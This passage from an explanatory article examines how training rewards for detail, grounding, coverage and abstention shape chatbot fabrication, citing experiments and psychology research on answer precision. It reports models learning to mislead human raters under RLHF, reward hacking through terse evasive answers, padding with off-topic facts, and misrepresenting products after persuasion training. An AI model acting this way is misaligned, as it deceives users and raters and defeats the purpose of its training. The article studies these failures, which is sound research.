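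The chance of noticing an error can also change during training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. On question answering, the rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a reward designed for the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. Much of the increase came from people accepting more wrong answers as right. If v fell from 0.6 to 0.4 in the lighthouse example, the best reply would change from the decade to the year, even under the same scoring rule.

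Fact-checking therefore weakens the argument considerably for claims that raters look up, but much less for invented personal experiences, obscure subjects and long answers with more claims than anyone has time to check.

### Taking away all the credit

Developers could also make a false detail cancel everything the reply has earned. This sounds severe, but it only sets k equal to s:

expected reward = s × (1 − v × (1 − p))

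The result is never negative, so a guess still scores at least as high as an "I don't know" that scores 0. If raters notice every error, the formula becomes s × p, which is accuracy-only grading with extra points for detail. In the lighthouse example, the year then scores 0.20 and the decade scores 0.35. The exact year scores higher than the decade if v is below about 0.77.

To encourage abstention, a scoring rule has to rank it above a wrong answer. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) includes a judging principle that does this: any invented date, event or source makes a reply "automatically inferior" to one without such a flaw. A short answer that chocolate is mainly cocoa beans would beat a long essay that wrongly adds coconut oil. By the same principle, "I don't know" should beat an invented year. The judge has instructions to treat implausible or unsupported details as inventions, so it should catch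 some that it can't disprove. But 1862 is a plausible year for a lighthouse to open, so a judge without the leaflet might accept it.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an honesty scale from 1 to 5 on which a confident, entirely wrong answer gets 1 and "I don't know" gets 3. If a fully correct answer gets 5, guessing has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. But a confident answer with minor errors also gets 3, so an answer with the right year and an invented day could score as well as "I don't know", and higher if the judge missed the error.

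Rules like these remove the incentive to guess when a guess is unlikely to be right and the judge can recognise a wrong answer. The earlier problem remains, because the rules have no effect on errors that the judge misses.

### Better-informed models

A model that knows the answer doesn't need to guess. If the chatbot learned enough to have a 95% chance of naming the right year, "In 1862" would earn at least 0.9 points however closely raters checked. The reward for detail would favour an answer that is also useful and probably true. If a chatbot knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and invents the other 40, learning 30 more answers would leave it inventing only 10, even with the same reward.

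This is a strong objection to any prediction that rewarding detail must make fabrication more common overall. But the incentive to guess remains on questions the model can't answer, because the break-even point depends on the scoring rule, not on how much the model knows. Kalai and colleagues argue that there will always be some such questions, since the necessary information may be unavailable or the question ambiguous.

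They also point out that knowing more can make it harder for a model to recognise what it doesn't know. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough. If it can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, training can only favour always answering or always abstaining. With a break-even point of 50% and answers that are right 65% of the time, always answering would get a higher reward than always abstaining, and 35% of the answers would be wrong.

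The premise that training finds the best-scoring reply also needs qualification. Reinforcement learning can increase the use of "I don't know" only if the chatbot sometimes produces it or developers add examples, and training may stop well short of the best policy. But training can make guesses more common when they score higher on average, without the chatbot calculating an expected reward, so chatbots' poor response to penalties stated in prompts doesn't refute the premise. There is also evidence that the reward matters in the other direction, since *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

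### Errors that come before the reward

Some fabrication begins in pre-training, the initial likelihood training on a large collection of text, before any rater is involved. Kalai and colleagues explain these errors by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and recognising them. Any language model can do the second task after a fashion, if a program labels a statement valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that a model that is bad at recognising valid statements must also produce invalid ones:

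error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − corrections

One correction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a person's birthday. The other is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated, which they usually are after pre-training.

Models learn to recognise misspelt words and rarely produce them because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen from the others. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pre-training should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many birthdays appear only once in the text, many others probably don't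 appear at all.

This holds even if every statement in the training text is true, so a reward for detail can't be the origin of all fabrication. But the errors can be avoided. A program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise output "I don't know" would never invent a birthday, though it would be a poor model of how people write. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to decline questions about unfamiliar people, as it apparently did for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

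The reward then affects how much of this early fabrication remains. Later training should make unsupported guesses less common if they score lower than "I don't know", but may preserve or increase them if they score higher. A high rate of fabrication in a finished chatbot therefore doesn't by itself show that a reward for detail caused it. To measure the reward's effect, researchers have to train the same model with different rewards and compare the results.

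## Training experiments that reward detail, accuracy or both

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards by using each to train copies of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They kept everything else the same, including the 4,000 training questions and the judges. Half of the questions came with a document to answer from. The other half came from real chatbot conversations and had no document.

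### Five rewards compared

The first component of the rewards is grounding, or G. A language model judge checks each sentence of an answer against the document, or against general knowledge if there is no document. G is 1 if every factual sentence is supported and 0 otherwise. An answer that makes no claims gets a 1, whereas LaMDA's groundedness score excluded such replies.

The second ingredient is coverage, or C. Two language models each listed the points that a good answer should contain, and a third merged their lists. Some points are required and others are optional:

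C = 0.8 × (required points covered ÷ all required points)

An answer that covers every required point can earn up to 0.2 more for optional ones.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Grounding only | G |
| Grounding and general detail | G + 0.1 × log(1 + F) + 0.1 × R |
| Grounding and coverage | 0.5 × G + 0.5 × C |
| Grounding, coverage and preference | 0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × R |
| Coverage only | C |

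F is the number of supported sentences. R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The judge is told not to focus on factuality.

This table gives each model's average results on four tests of long factual answers. "Grounded" is the percentage of answers with no unsupported sentence.

| Reward | Qwen: grounded | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: claims per answer | DeepSeek: grounded | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: claims per answer |
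|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Grounding and general detail | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Grounding and coverage | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 49.9% | 0.457 | 17.3 |
| Grounding, coverage and preference | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |
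| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |

Some of the DeepSeek figures are doubtful. The paper's separate results for each test imply that the "grounding only" and "general detail" rows should be swapped, and that the reward with all three parts gave about 45% grounded and 0.44 coverage. These corrections don't change the overall pattern.

### Rewarding coverage alone

Training for coverage alone had roughly the effect the expected-reward argument predicts. The share of Qwen's answers that were fully grounded fell from 21.4% to 9.7%, while the number of claims per answer rose from 16 to 36. DeepSeek's results changed in the same direction.

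But this doesn't show that Qwen became readier to invent things. A longer answer has more chances to fail an all-or-nothing test. On FACTS Grounding, which asks questions about supplied documents, about 44% of the original model's answers were fully grounded, with 9.5 claims each. After training for coverage, the figures were 25% and 28 claims. If every claim had the same independent chance of being supported, that chance would be:

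original model: 0.44^(1/9.5) ≈ 0.92

trained for coverage: 0.25^(1/28) ≈ 0.95

On these figures, each claim became slightly more reliable, but the average number of unsupported claims per answer rose from about 0.8 to about 1.4. The calculation is rough because claims in the same answer aren't independent, but Wang and colleagues do report that support for individual claims changed much less during training than the all-or-nothing score. Some of the unsupported claims may be true but missing from the document.

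The closed-book version of FActScore, which asks for biographies from memory, should be a better test of fabrication, but Qwen's results on it don't show which reward works better. The original model gave a fully grounded biography about 10% of the time, and every trained version did so less than 1% of the time, including the one trained only for grounding. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to how little the models know about the people.

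### How the uninformative reply came back

Rewarding grounding alone raised the share of Qwen's answers that were fully grounded from 21.4% to 41.2%, but coverage fell from 0.459 to 0.334. On FACTS Grounding, the number of claims per answer halved.

Under this formula, an answer with one unsupported sentence loses the whole reward, while leaving out something the user needs doesn't lower it, so the safest answer contains almost no information. In early runs with DeepSeek, answers became much shorter within a few training steps because short answers were unlikely to contain a mistake. The film chatbot of 2015 also fell back on uninformative replies, but it did so because "I don't know" was a fairly probable reply to almost any message.

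Wang and colleagues responded with a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, and the results in the table come from training that already included it. The penalty was meant to stop evasion, but it probably also punishes honest abstention. Under the grounding reward, a long answer full of invented detail scores 0, while a bare "I don't know" presumably scores below 0.

About two-thirds of the fall in Qwen's coverage comes from closed-book FActScore, where coverage fell from 0.39 to below 0.05 with every reward, so that drop wasn't specific to the grounding reward. On the other three tests, average coverage fell from 0.48 to 0.43, with a clear fall on FACTS Grounding and very slight rises on the other two. DeepSeek gives stronger evidence that the grounding reward reduces coverage, since its coverage fell on all four tests.

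Adding coverage to the reward makes leaving things out expensive. Suppose a question has eight required points and no optional ones, and the model makes one claim about each point it covers. Each claim has an independent 95% chance of being supported. These are the average scores, ignoring the penalty for short answers:

| Answer | Grounding only | Coverage only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
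| "I don't know" | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Covers two points | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Covers all eight | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

With the combined reward, the fullest answer scores highest. If each claim had a 70% chance of being supported, the full answer would score 0.43, below the 0.50 for "I don't know". The two would score equally at about 82% per claim, so this reward can favour detail on subjects where the model is reliable and abstention where it isn't. However, one unsupported sentence reduces G to 0, after which further inventions don't lower the reward and may earn coverage.

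The three-part reward improved both models on both measures. Qwen's grounded answers rose from 21.4% to 27.3% and its coverage from 0.459 to 0.499, even though it made over 50% more claims per answer. The two-part reward also improved both measures for both models, and for DeepSeek it gave more grounded answers than the three-part reward, with nearly the same coverage. The paper gives no margins of error, so it's hard to say which combination is better. But both results show that rewarding detail doesn't have to make answers less well supported.

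### An earlier attempt to stop evasion

Several of the same researchers had met this problem before. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a long answer 1 point if all its claims had support and 0 otherwise, then took off up to 0.2 points if it contained little information. Here are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Fully accurate before | Fully accurate after | Claims before | Claims after |
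|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 47.1% | 79.4% | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| FActScore | 5.0% | 44.2% | 16.6 | 8.0 |
| LongFact | 38.0% | 73.0% | 22.6 | 14.7 |

An answer with no claims counted as fully accurate. The researchers read the FActScore answers and found that the trained Qwen models declined about 30% of the questions, so refusals may account for much of the 44.2%. They don't account for all of the improvement, because the share of individual claims that were correct also rose, from 28.7% to 75.7%.

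The researchers describe the brief, uninformative answers as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. They tried two other ways to encourage fuller answers. One gave credit when a judge rated the new answer more informative than the original model's. This hardly changed the number of claims. The judge had instructions to ignore accuracy, but the researchers suspect it still favored the shorter, more accurate answers.

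The other method rewarded the number of claims, supported or not, up to the number in the original model's answer. The model did write more, but its accuracy was the lowest of the three methods on all three tests, even though the reward also included a score for accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that rewarding the amount of detail without checking it makes answers less accurate.

### Counting only supported detail

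Wang and colleagues took their "general detail" reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta that first appeared in 2025. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with this reward:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that a program can support by searching the web. The first term is close to precision, the share of claims that are supported. The second term rewards supported detail, but each extra supported claim adds less than the one before. R is again 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's.

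The first term gives "I don't know" the lowest possible score, whereas Wang and colleagues' grounding score gives it the highest. "I don't know" makes no claims, so it earns 0, the same as an answer in which every claim is false. An answer with one true claim and nine false ones earns 1 ÷ 11, or 0.09. The term also favours longer answers. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim earns 0.50 and an answer with ten earns 0.91.

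Chen and colleagues tried several weights. The table gives averages over six tests, and the last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
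| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper's main result, a gain of 23.1 percentage points in precision with 23% more supported claims, comes from the fourth row, where the detail term has a weight of zero. A reward for detail therefore can't explain the extra detail, but the precision term tends to favour longer answers, which may have helped.

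The last row better shows the effect of rewarding detail. Compared with the fourth row, supported claims rose by 52% and unsupported claims by 57%. Precision barely changed, but the average answer contained six more unsupported claims. That was still five fewer than in the original model's answers, so when accuracy was also rewarded, a strong reward for detail reversed only part of the reduction in unsupported claims.

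When the reward covered detail but left out the preference term, precision and the number of supported claims both rose. Judges liked the answers less, though, because the model had padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, admitted that it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Under the definitions in the lighthouse example, those facts were detailed and supported but didn't fit the question.

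Chen and colleagues also tried offline training, in which the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons instead of from scores on its new answers. Precision reached 67.8%, about the same as in the main result, but judges preferred the model's answers over the original model's only 37.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the better result of online training to both its fuller reward and learning from the model's own new answers. The reward probably explains much of the difference, because judges also preferred the answers only 43.5% of the time when online training rewarded precision alone.

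Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, had already pointed out that a model could get very high precision by making only the one statement it was most confident about. Their solution combines precision with a second score, the number of statements divided by 100, up to a maximum of 1:

combined score = 2 × precision × quantity ÷ (precision + quantity)

Training treats an answer as good if it scores above 0.75. As the paper defines it, the quantity score counts every statement, true or false. An answer with 50 statements, all true, would score 0.67 and fail, while one with 100 statements, 30 of them false, would score 0.82 and pass. A score meant to discourage evasive answers can therefore easily reward padding. A second part of the training works against this by penalising individual sentences that contain unsupported statements, and Huang and Chen report that their models gave more information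 without losing precision.

### Changing the reward for abstention

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, isolated the effect of the reward for abstaining. They trained two versions of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, giving both 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The versions differed only in the score for "I don't know", which was −3 for the first and 0 for the second. Both learned to answer familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, the first increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained.

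For biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for each correct fact and took away 3 for each incorrect one. Including a fact therefore raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an unfamiliar title, a model without this training described a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The trained model said only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

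The benefit depended heavily on who, or what, did the scoring. Checking every fact during training would have been too slow, so a reward model estimated the scores:

| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plots |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human-written texts | 47% | 45% |
| Ordinary reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The ordinary reward model learned from texts written by GPT-3.5, which had knowledge that the reward model lacked. As a result, it gave high scores to unfamiliar claims whether or not they were true. The cautious reward model learned from texts written by a model with the same knowledge, where unfamiliar claims were usually false.

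Even a small reward for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers. Wang and colleagues (2025) scored short answers at 1 for right, 0 for wrong and 0.1 for declining to answer, so guessing had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the guess had more than a 10% chance of being right. On SimpleQA, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, while its right answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. On TriviaQA, an easier set, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. The same training also covered long answers, so the reward for abstaining may not explain all of these changes.

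The habit of abstaining didn't carry over well to new prompts. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed this instruction from every test prompt, the model didn't correctly identify any unanswerable questions. They recommend always including the instruction, but users who write their own prompts may leave it out.

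### When preferences leave out truth

Most chatbots learn partly from general preferences, and a judge may prefer one answer to another without checking either. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the example of someone who asks for the capital of Australia. A judge might prefer the confident, more detailed answer that it is Sydney, the country's "largest and most iconic city", to the plain and correct "Canberra".

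Researchers trained seven open models on preference comparisons using direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that needs no separate reward model. They then repeated the training, but swapped the preferred and rejected answers when only the preferred one contained a falsehood. They also gave extra weight to pairs in which only one answer was factual. The table shows the share of answers that a judge scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

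| Model | Original | Ordinary DPO | Corrected DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse, and the corrected version beat ordinary DPO every time. So preference training can increase false answers, and checking the same comparisons for truth can largely prevent this increase.

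Several things weaken the first of these conclusions. Chaduvula and colleagues had added artificially corrupted answers to the data, so the "ordinary" training wasn't quite what a developer would do. On a different set of questions, ordinary DPO raised the rate for six of the seven models, but by no more than four percentage points. The judge's factuality scores also depended partly on whether a reply was ethical. It gave 1 out of 10 to a reply that complied with a request for help breaking encryption, partly because the reply was unethical. Nobody measured whether the preferred answers were more detailed, so the experiment tested training on preferences in general.

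### Length as a substitute for quality

Learned rewards have the well-known fault of favouring long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of comparisons, and the answers became longer each time. To see how much of the improvement in reward was due to length, they compared rewards for answers of similar length before and after training. They also trained models with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The last two columns give the percentage of comparisons in which simulated judges preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

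| Comparisons | Average length in tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from preferences. The simulated judges may have favoured long answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though these answers were longer than those produced after length-only training.

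The raters in the WebGPT comparisons only slightly preferred longer answers. Always picking the longer answer would have matched their choices 55.7% of the time. The reward model trained on those choices relied on length much more heavily, with a correlation of 0.72 between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned the length pattern easily and learned little from many other examples.

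Since then, some developers have overcorrected for reward models' bias towards long answers. Fein and colleagues had five reward models pick between right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems, then made the right answers much wordier. An older model picked the right answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the bias, more often picked the short wrong answer instead. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as superficial features that affect reward models' scores.

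Penalising length during training can reduce accuracy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a learned reward and subtracted points for each token. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer TriviaQA questions correctly. Its multiple-choice results stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

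Lamparth and colleagues explain that features such as length and confidence tend to occur together in answers that reward models score highly. If developers stop rewarding one feature, training can shift towards another. Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers won't reveal this shift, because it appears only in the answers that the newly trained chatbot writes. They reviewed 30 published corrections for reward biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. So a developer who cuts length to discourage invented detail should also check how confident the remaining claims sound and how often they are right.

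### Different meanings of "detail"

The experiments used four substitutes for specificity, and a model can raise each of them without giving a better answer:

| What the reward counts | How a model can raise it |
|---|---|
| Length | Adding filler |
| All claims | Inventing facts |
| Supported claims | Adding true facts that don't answer the question |
| Points on a checklist | Inventing facts about the listed points |

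Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from which claims they counted. Counting all claims lowered accuracy, while counting only supported ones left precision almost unchanged. None of the four studies measures how specific a single claim is. "In 1862" and "In the 1860s" each count as one supported claim if they are true, so these experiments don't test whether a reward makes a model give the year instead of the decade. They show what happens when a model is rewarded for making more claims, which is related but easier to measure.

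The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and several could answer very few of the questions from memory. A more knowledgeable model could more often earn a reward for coverage with true statements, so the effect on a leading chatbot might be weaker. The direction of the effects is more convincing than their size, because similar trade-offs appeared in models from several families.

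Language models did nearly all of the scoring, and sometimes the same model helped both to set the reward and to measure the result. Scores could differ widely between judge models. After DeepSeek was trained for coverage alone, one judge model rated 19% of its FACTS Grounding answers as fully supported, and another rated 39% that way. Chen and colleagues did no human checks, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. Chaduvula and colleagues compared a sample of their judge model's scores with human scores and found a correlation of 0.8.

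### No separate test of interestingness

None of these experiments rewarded interestingness by itself and then measured whether the replies were true. LaMDA's training rewarded interestingness, but only together with sensibleness, specificity and safety. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 study, a judge compared each model's creative writing with a fixed rival's. The original Qwen won 20.8% of the time, the version trained for grounding alone won 10.8%, and the version trained for coverage alone won 37.6%. These results suggest that a strict accuracy reward can make writing duller, but they don't show whether a reward for livelier writing would make factual answers less accurate.

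El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran a test closer to that question. They trained models to win over simulated audiences, for example with sales pitches, and measured how often the pitches misrepresented the product. For Qwen3-8B, misrepresentation rose by 57% with one training method and 40% with another when detailed biographies described the audiences. It rose by 8.5% and 6%, respectively, when the descriptions gave only demographic facts. For Llama-3.1-8B, with the detailed biographies, it rose by 5.7% and 14%. The smaller increases are within the normal variation between runs, and even the largest started from a low rate of misrepresentation. An audience may also choose a pitch because it promises more, whether or not it is interesting. A proper test would train the same model with and without a score for interestingness, and check the facts separately in answers of similar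 length.

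## Answers that match their level of detail to what the model knows

A chatbot that isn't sure of an exact date can give the year or the decade, which is more likely to be right, instead of inventing a date or answering "I don't know", as in the lighthouse example. Psychologists call an answer's level of detail its grain size, so an exact date is fine-grained and a century is coarse. They studied how people choose a grain size long before researchers tried to get chatbots to do it.

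### How people choose a grain size

In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) described choosing how precise an estimate to give as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In one of their tests, recounted in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), people saw two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct number was 159. Although only the wide range contains 159, 90% of people said the narrow range was the better estimate.

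This preference is reasonable because the narrow range is close to the truth, and the wide one would be little help to someone ordering a flag for each country. But a nearly correct answer is useful only for some questions. A date of birth that is nine days off is useless on a passport application, and a nearly correct legal citation may lead to a different case.

In a later study, Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answers to questions such as the height of Mount Everest. The ranges contained the answer only 43% of the time. To reach 95%, a typical participant would have had to make them 17 times as wide. Overconfidence may explain part of this, but people also seem to avoid ranges that are too wide to be useful. Yaniv and Foster note that a listener can tell at once whether an estimate is informative, but may not find out until much later whether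 it is accurate. Similarly, someone who rates a chatbot's replies without looking anything up can tell how informative they are but may not know whether they are accurate.

The ranges did at least show roughly how far off people might be. Yaniv and Foster let another group choose their own level of precision, then compared each error with the width of the range:

error ratio = (correct answer − middle of range) ÷ width of range

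The ratio exceeded 10 in either direction for only 1.8% of answers. Someone who names a decade may well be off by a decade or two, but is hardly ever off by a century.

Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, studied how people choose the level of detail in their answers. They had 40 students answer 40 questions at two levels of detail, for example by giving both a 2-year and a 10-year period for the fall of the Berlin Wall. The students then imagined they were expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which of the two answers to give.

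| Answers | Share that were right |
|---|---|
| All the fine-grained ones | 32% |
| All the coarse ones | 75% |
| The ones the students picked | 59% |

The students could tell, though not very reliably, when they knew enough for a precise answer. The fine-grained answer was right 50% of the time when they picked it, but would have been right only 21% of the time when they picked the coarse one. Goldsmith and colleagues explain the choices by proposing that people give the most precise answer they think is likely enough to be right, and that how likely it must be depends on how much a mistake matters.

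The rule works less well when people overestimate that chance. In a second experiment, participants gave their fine-grained answers an average 45% chance of being right, but only 28% were. They gave their coarse answers a 71% chance, and 65% were right. They were therefore more overconfident about fine-grained answers, which would have pushed them towards giving too much detail.

The rule would also require people who know very little to give ranges too wide to be useful. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008) gives the example of someone with no idea when Disney's *Snow White* came out, who would have to answer "between 1880 and 1970". In practice, people give narrower answers. When participants could make their ranges as wide as they liked, they still got only 37% of the hardest questions right, compared with 63% of the easier ones. They also reported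 less confidence in their answers to the hard questions, so they knew those answers were doubtful. Ackerman and Goldsmith conclude that people also have a minimum level of informativeness, and will often give a doubtful answer to avoid going below it.

Another group could answer "don't know", and did so for about 38% of the questions. They gave fewer answers they doubted, but their answers were hardly more accurate than the first group's, at 39% for hard questions and 65% for easier ones. Letting people decline doesn't help much if they are confident in their wrong answers.

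### Why "around 70" can be better than a range

Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Optimality of Vagueness* that a vague expression can sometimes convey more than a precise one. Suppose someone is asked how many people were at a party. They are certain it was between 40 and 100, think 70 is the most likely number, and see an 80% chance that it was between 60 and 80.

A speaker whose best guess is 70 could say "between 40 and 100", which is safe but doesn't show that 70 is more likely than 45. The narrower "between 60 and 80" has a one-in-five chance of being false, and adding "I'm 80% confident" is cumbersome. By saying "around 70", the speaker can show which numbers are most likely without ruling out 85.

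"Around 70" can convey that numbers near 70 are more likely because the listener doesn't know exactly how far "around" stretches. Suppose the listener thinks it might mean within 10, within 20 or within 30. Then 75 fits all three meanings, 85 fits two and 95 fits only one, so the listener will think numbers near 70 more likely, as the speaker does. "Between" has fixed limits, so it doesn't make the middle of the range seem more likely. The argument depends on the speaker having a likeliest number in mind. If every number from 40 to 100 seemed equally likely to the speaker, "around 70" would be misleading.

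*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, an essay about forecasting, takes the opposite view and recommends giving a precise estimate and saying how firm it is. Someone who guesses that an event has a 12% chance may round it to 10%, or call it "pretty unlikely", so as not to seem too sure. But the essay points out that people don't always mean round numbers as approximations. Its advice suits a forecast, where 12% is the speaker's real best guess, but works less well when a model is asked for a birthday and has no idea of the day, because it then has no best guess worth giving.

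A vague answer is also harder to grade. There is no agreed year at which "born around 1831" becomes false. This may be one reason chatbot researchers have mostly used years, places and other categories with clearer limits.

### One sentence at several levels of detail

Suppose a visitor asks a chatbot about Ellen Marsh, the lighthouse's first keeper. (She and the percentages below are made up.) Each version of the sentence follows logically from the one above it, so it is at least as likely to be right.

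| Version | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| "She was born on 9 June 1831 in Whitby." | 6% |
| "She was born in 1831 in Whitby." | 40% |
| "She was born in the early 1830s in Yorkshire." | 85% |
| "She was born in the nineteenth century in England." | 98% |
| "She was born." | 100% |

At a threshold of 80%, the rule from Goldsmith and colleagues selects the third version. At 95%, it selects the fourth, which gives the visitor almost no new information, because the lighthouse opened in 1862 and its first keeper was very probably born in that century anyway.

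To use this rule, a chatbot needs a list of possible answers at different levels of detail and a reasonable estimate of how likely each is to be right. Researchers have tried several ways of getting both.

### Looking for what the answers have in common

In December 2023, ChatGPT gave three different birthdays for the economist Mark Bils: 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The correct date is 1 December 1958. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses this example to show that a model may have good information only about the year but still add a day and a month. The first date is precise to the day but 254 days off, so its error ratio is 254, while people in Yaniv and Foster's study rarely went above 10.

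Yona and colleagues proposed a method that samples several answers to the same question, then has a language model state what they have in common. If the answers share nothing meaningful, the result is "I don't know". For Bils, the method should return "1958". For Ellen Marsh, the answers "9 June 1831", "2 March 1831" and "17 October 1832" might produce "the early 1830s".

An ordinary test would mark "1958" as wrong if its answer key contained only the full date. Yona and colleagues therefore added coarser answers to about 12,000 questions, using short descriptions from the database Wikidata and a language model to write them. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level, but finer answers score higher for informativeness:

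informativeness = e^(−λ × (level − 1))

Level 1 is the most detailed, and λ sets how quickly the score falls as answers become less detailed. If λ is 0.5, the first three levels score 1, 0.61 and 0.37. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so scoring informativeness alone would reward guessing. Readers therefore also need the accuracy score, which excludes "I don't know" answers.

The tests used two versions of Google's PaLM 2. When the medium-sized version answered in the ordinary way, half of its answers were wrong and about 5% were right at a coarser level. Allowing it to answer "I don't know" cut the errors to between 35% and 37%, but it then declined about 20% of the questions. Combining several answers cut the errors by about as much, and the model declined only 7% of the questions because 20% of its answers were now coarse but right. The model could therefore partly answer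 many of the questions it would otherwise have declined.

The benefit was largest for obscure subjects. This could mean that models have learned coarse facts about obscure people, but coarse answers are also easier to guess. As Yona and colleagues acknowledge, a model could guess from a Russian-sounding name that someone was born in Russia. The method also can't detect an invented detail that the model repeats every time.

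### Removing claims until an error rate is met

A longer answer usually mixes claims of different reliability. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the doubtful ones, and use a statistical technique called conformal prediction to decide how many have to go. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 answers a set of sample questions and splits each answer into separate claims.
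2. Each claim gets a confidence score. The best score they tried counts how often the claim turns up in five other answers to the same question.
3. People check the claims. For each answer, the researchers find its safe threshold, which is the lowest score at which deleting every claim below it leaves only true ones, and at which any stricter threshold would too.
4. They rank these thresholds and choose one high enough for the accuracy they want.
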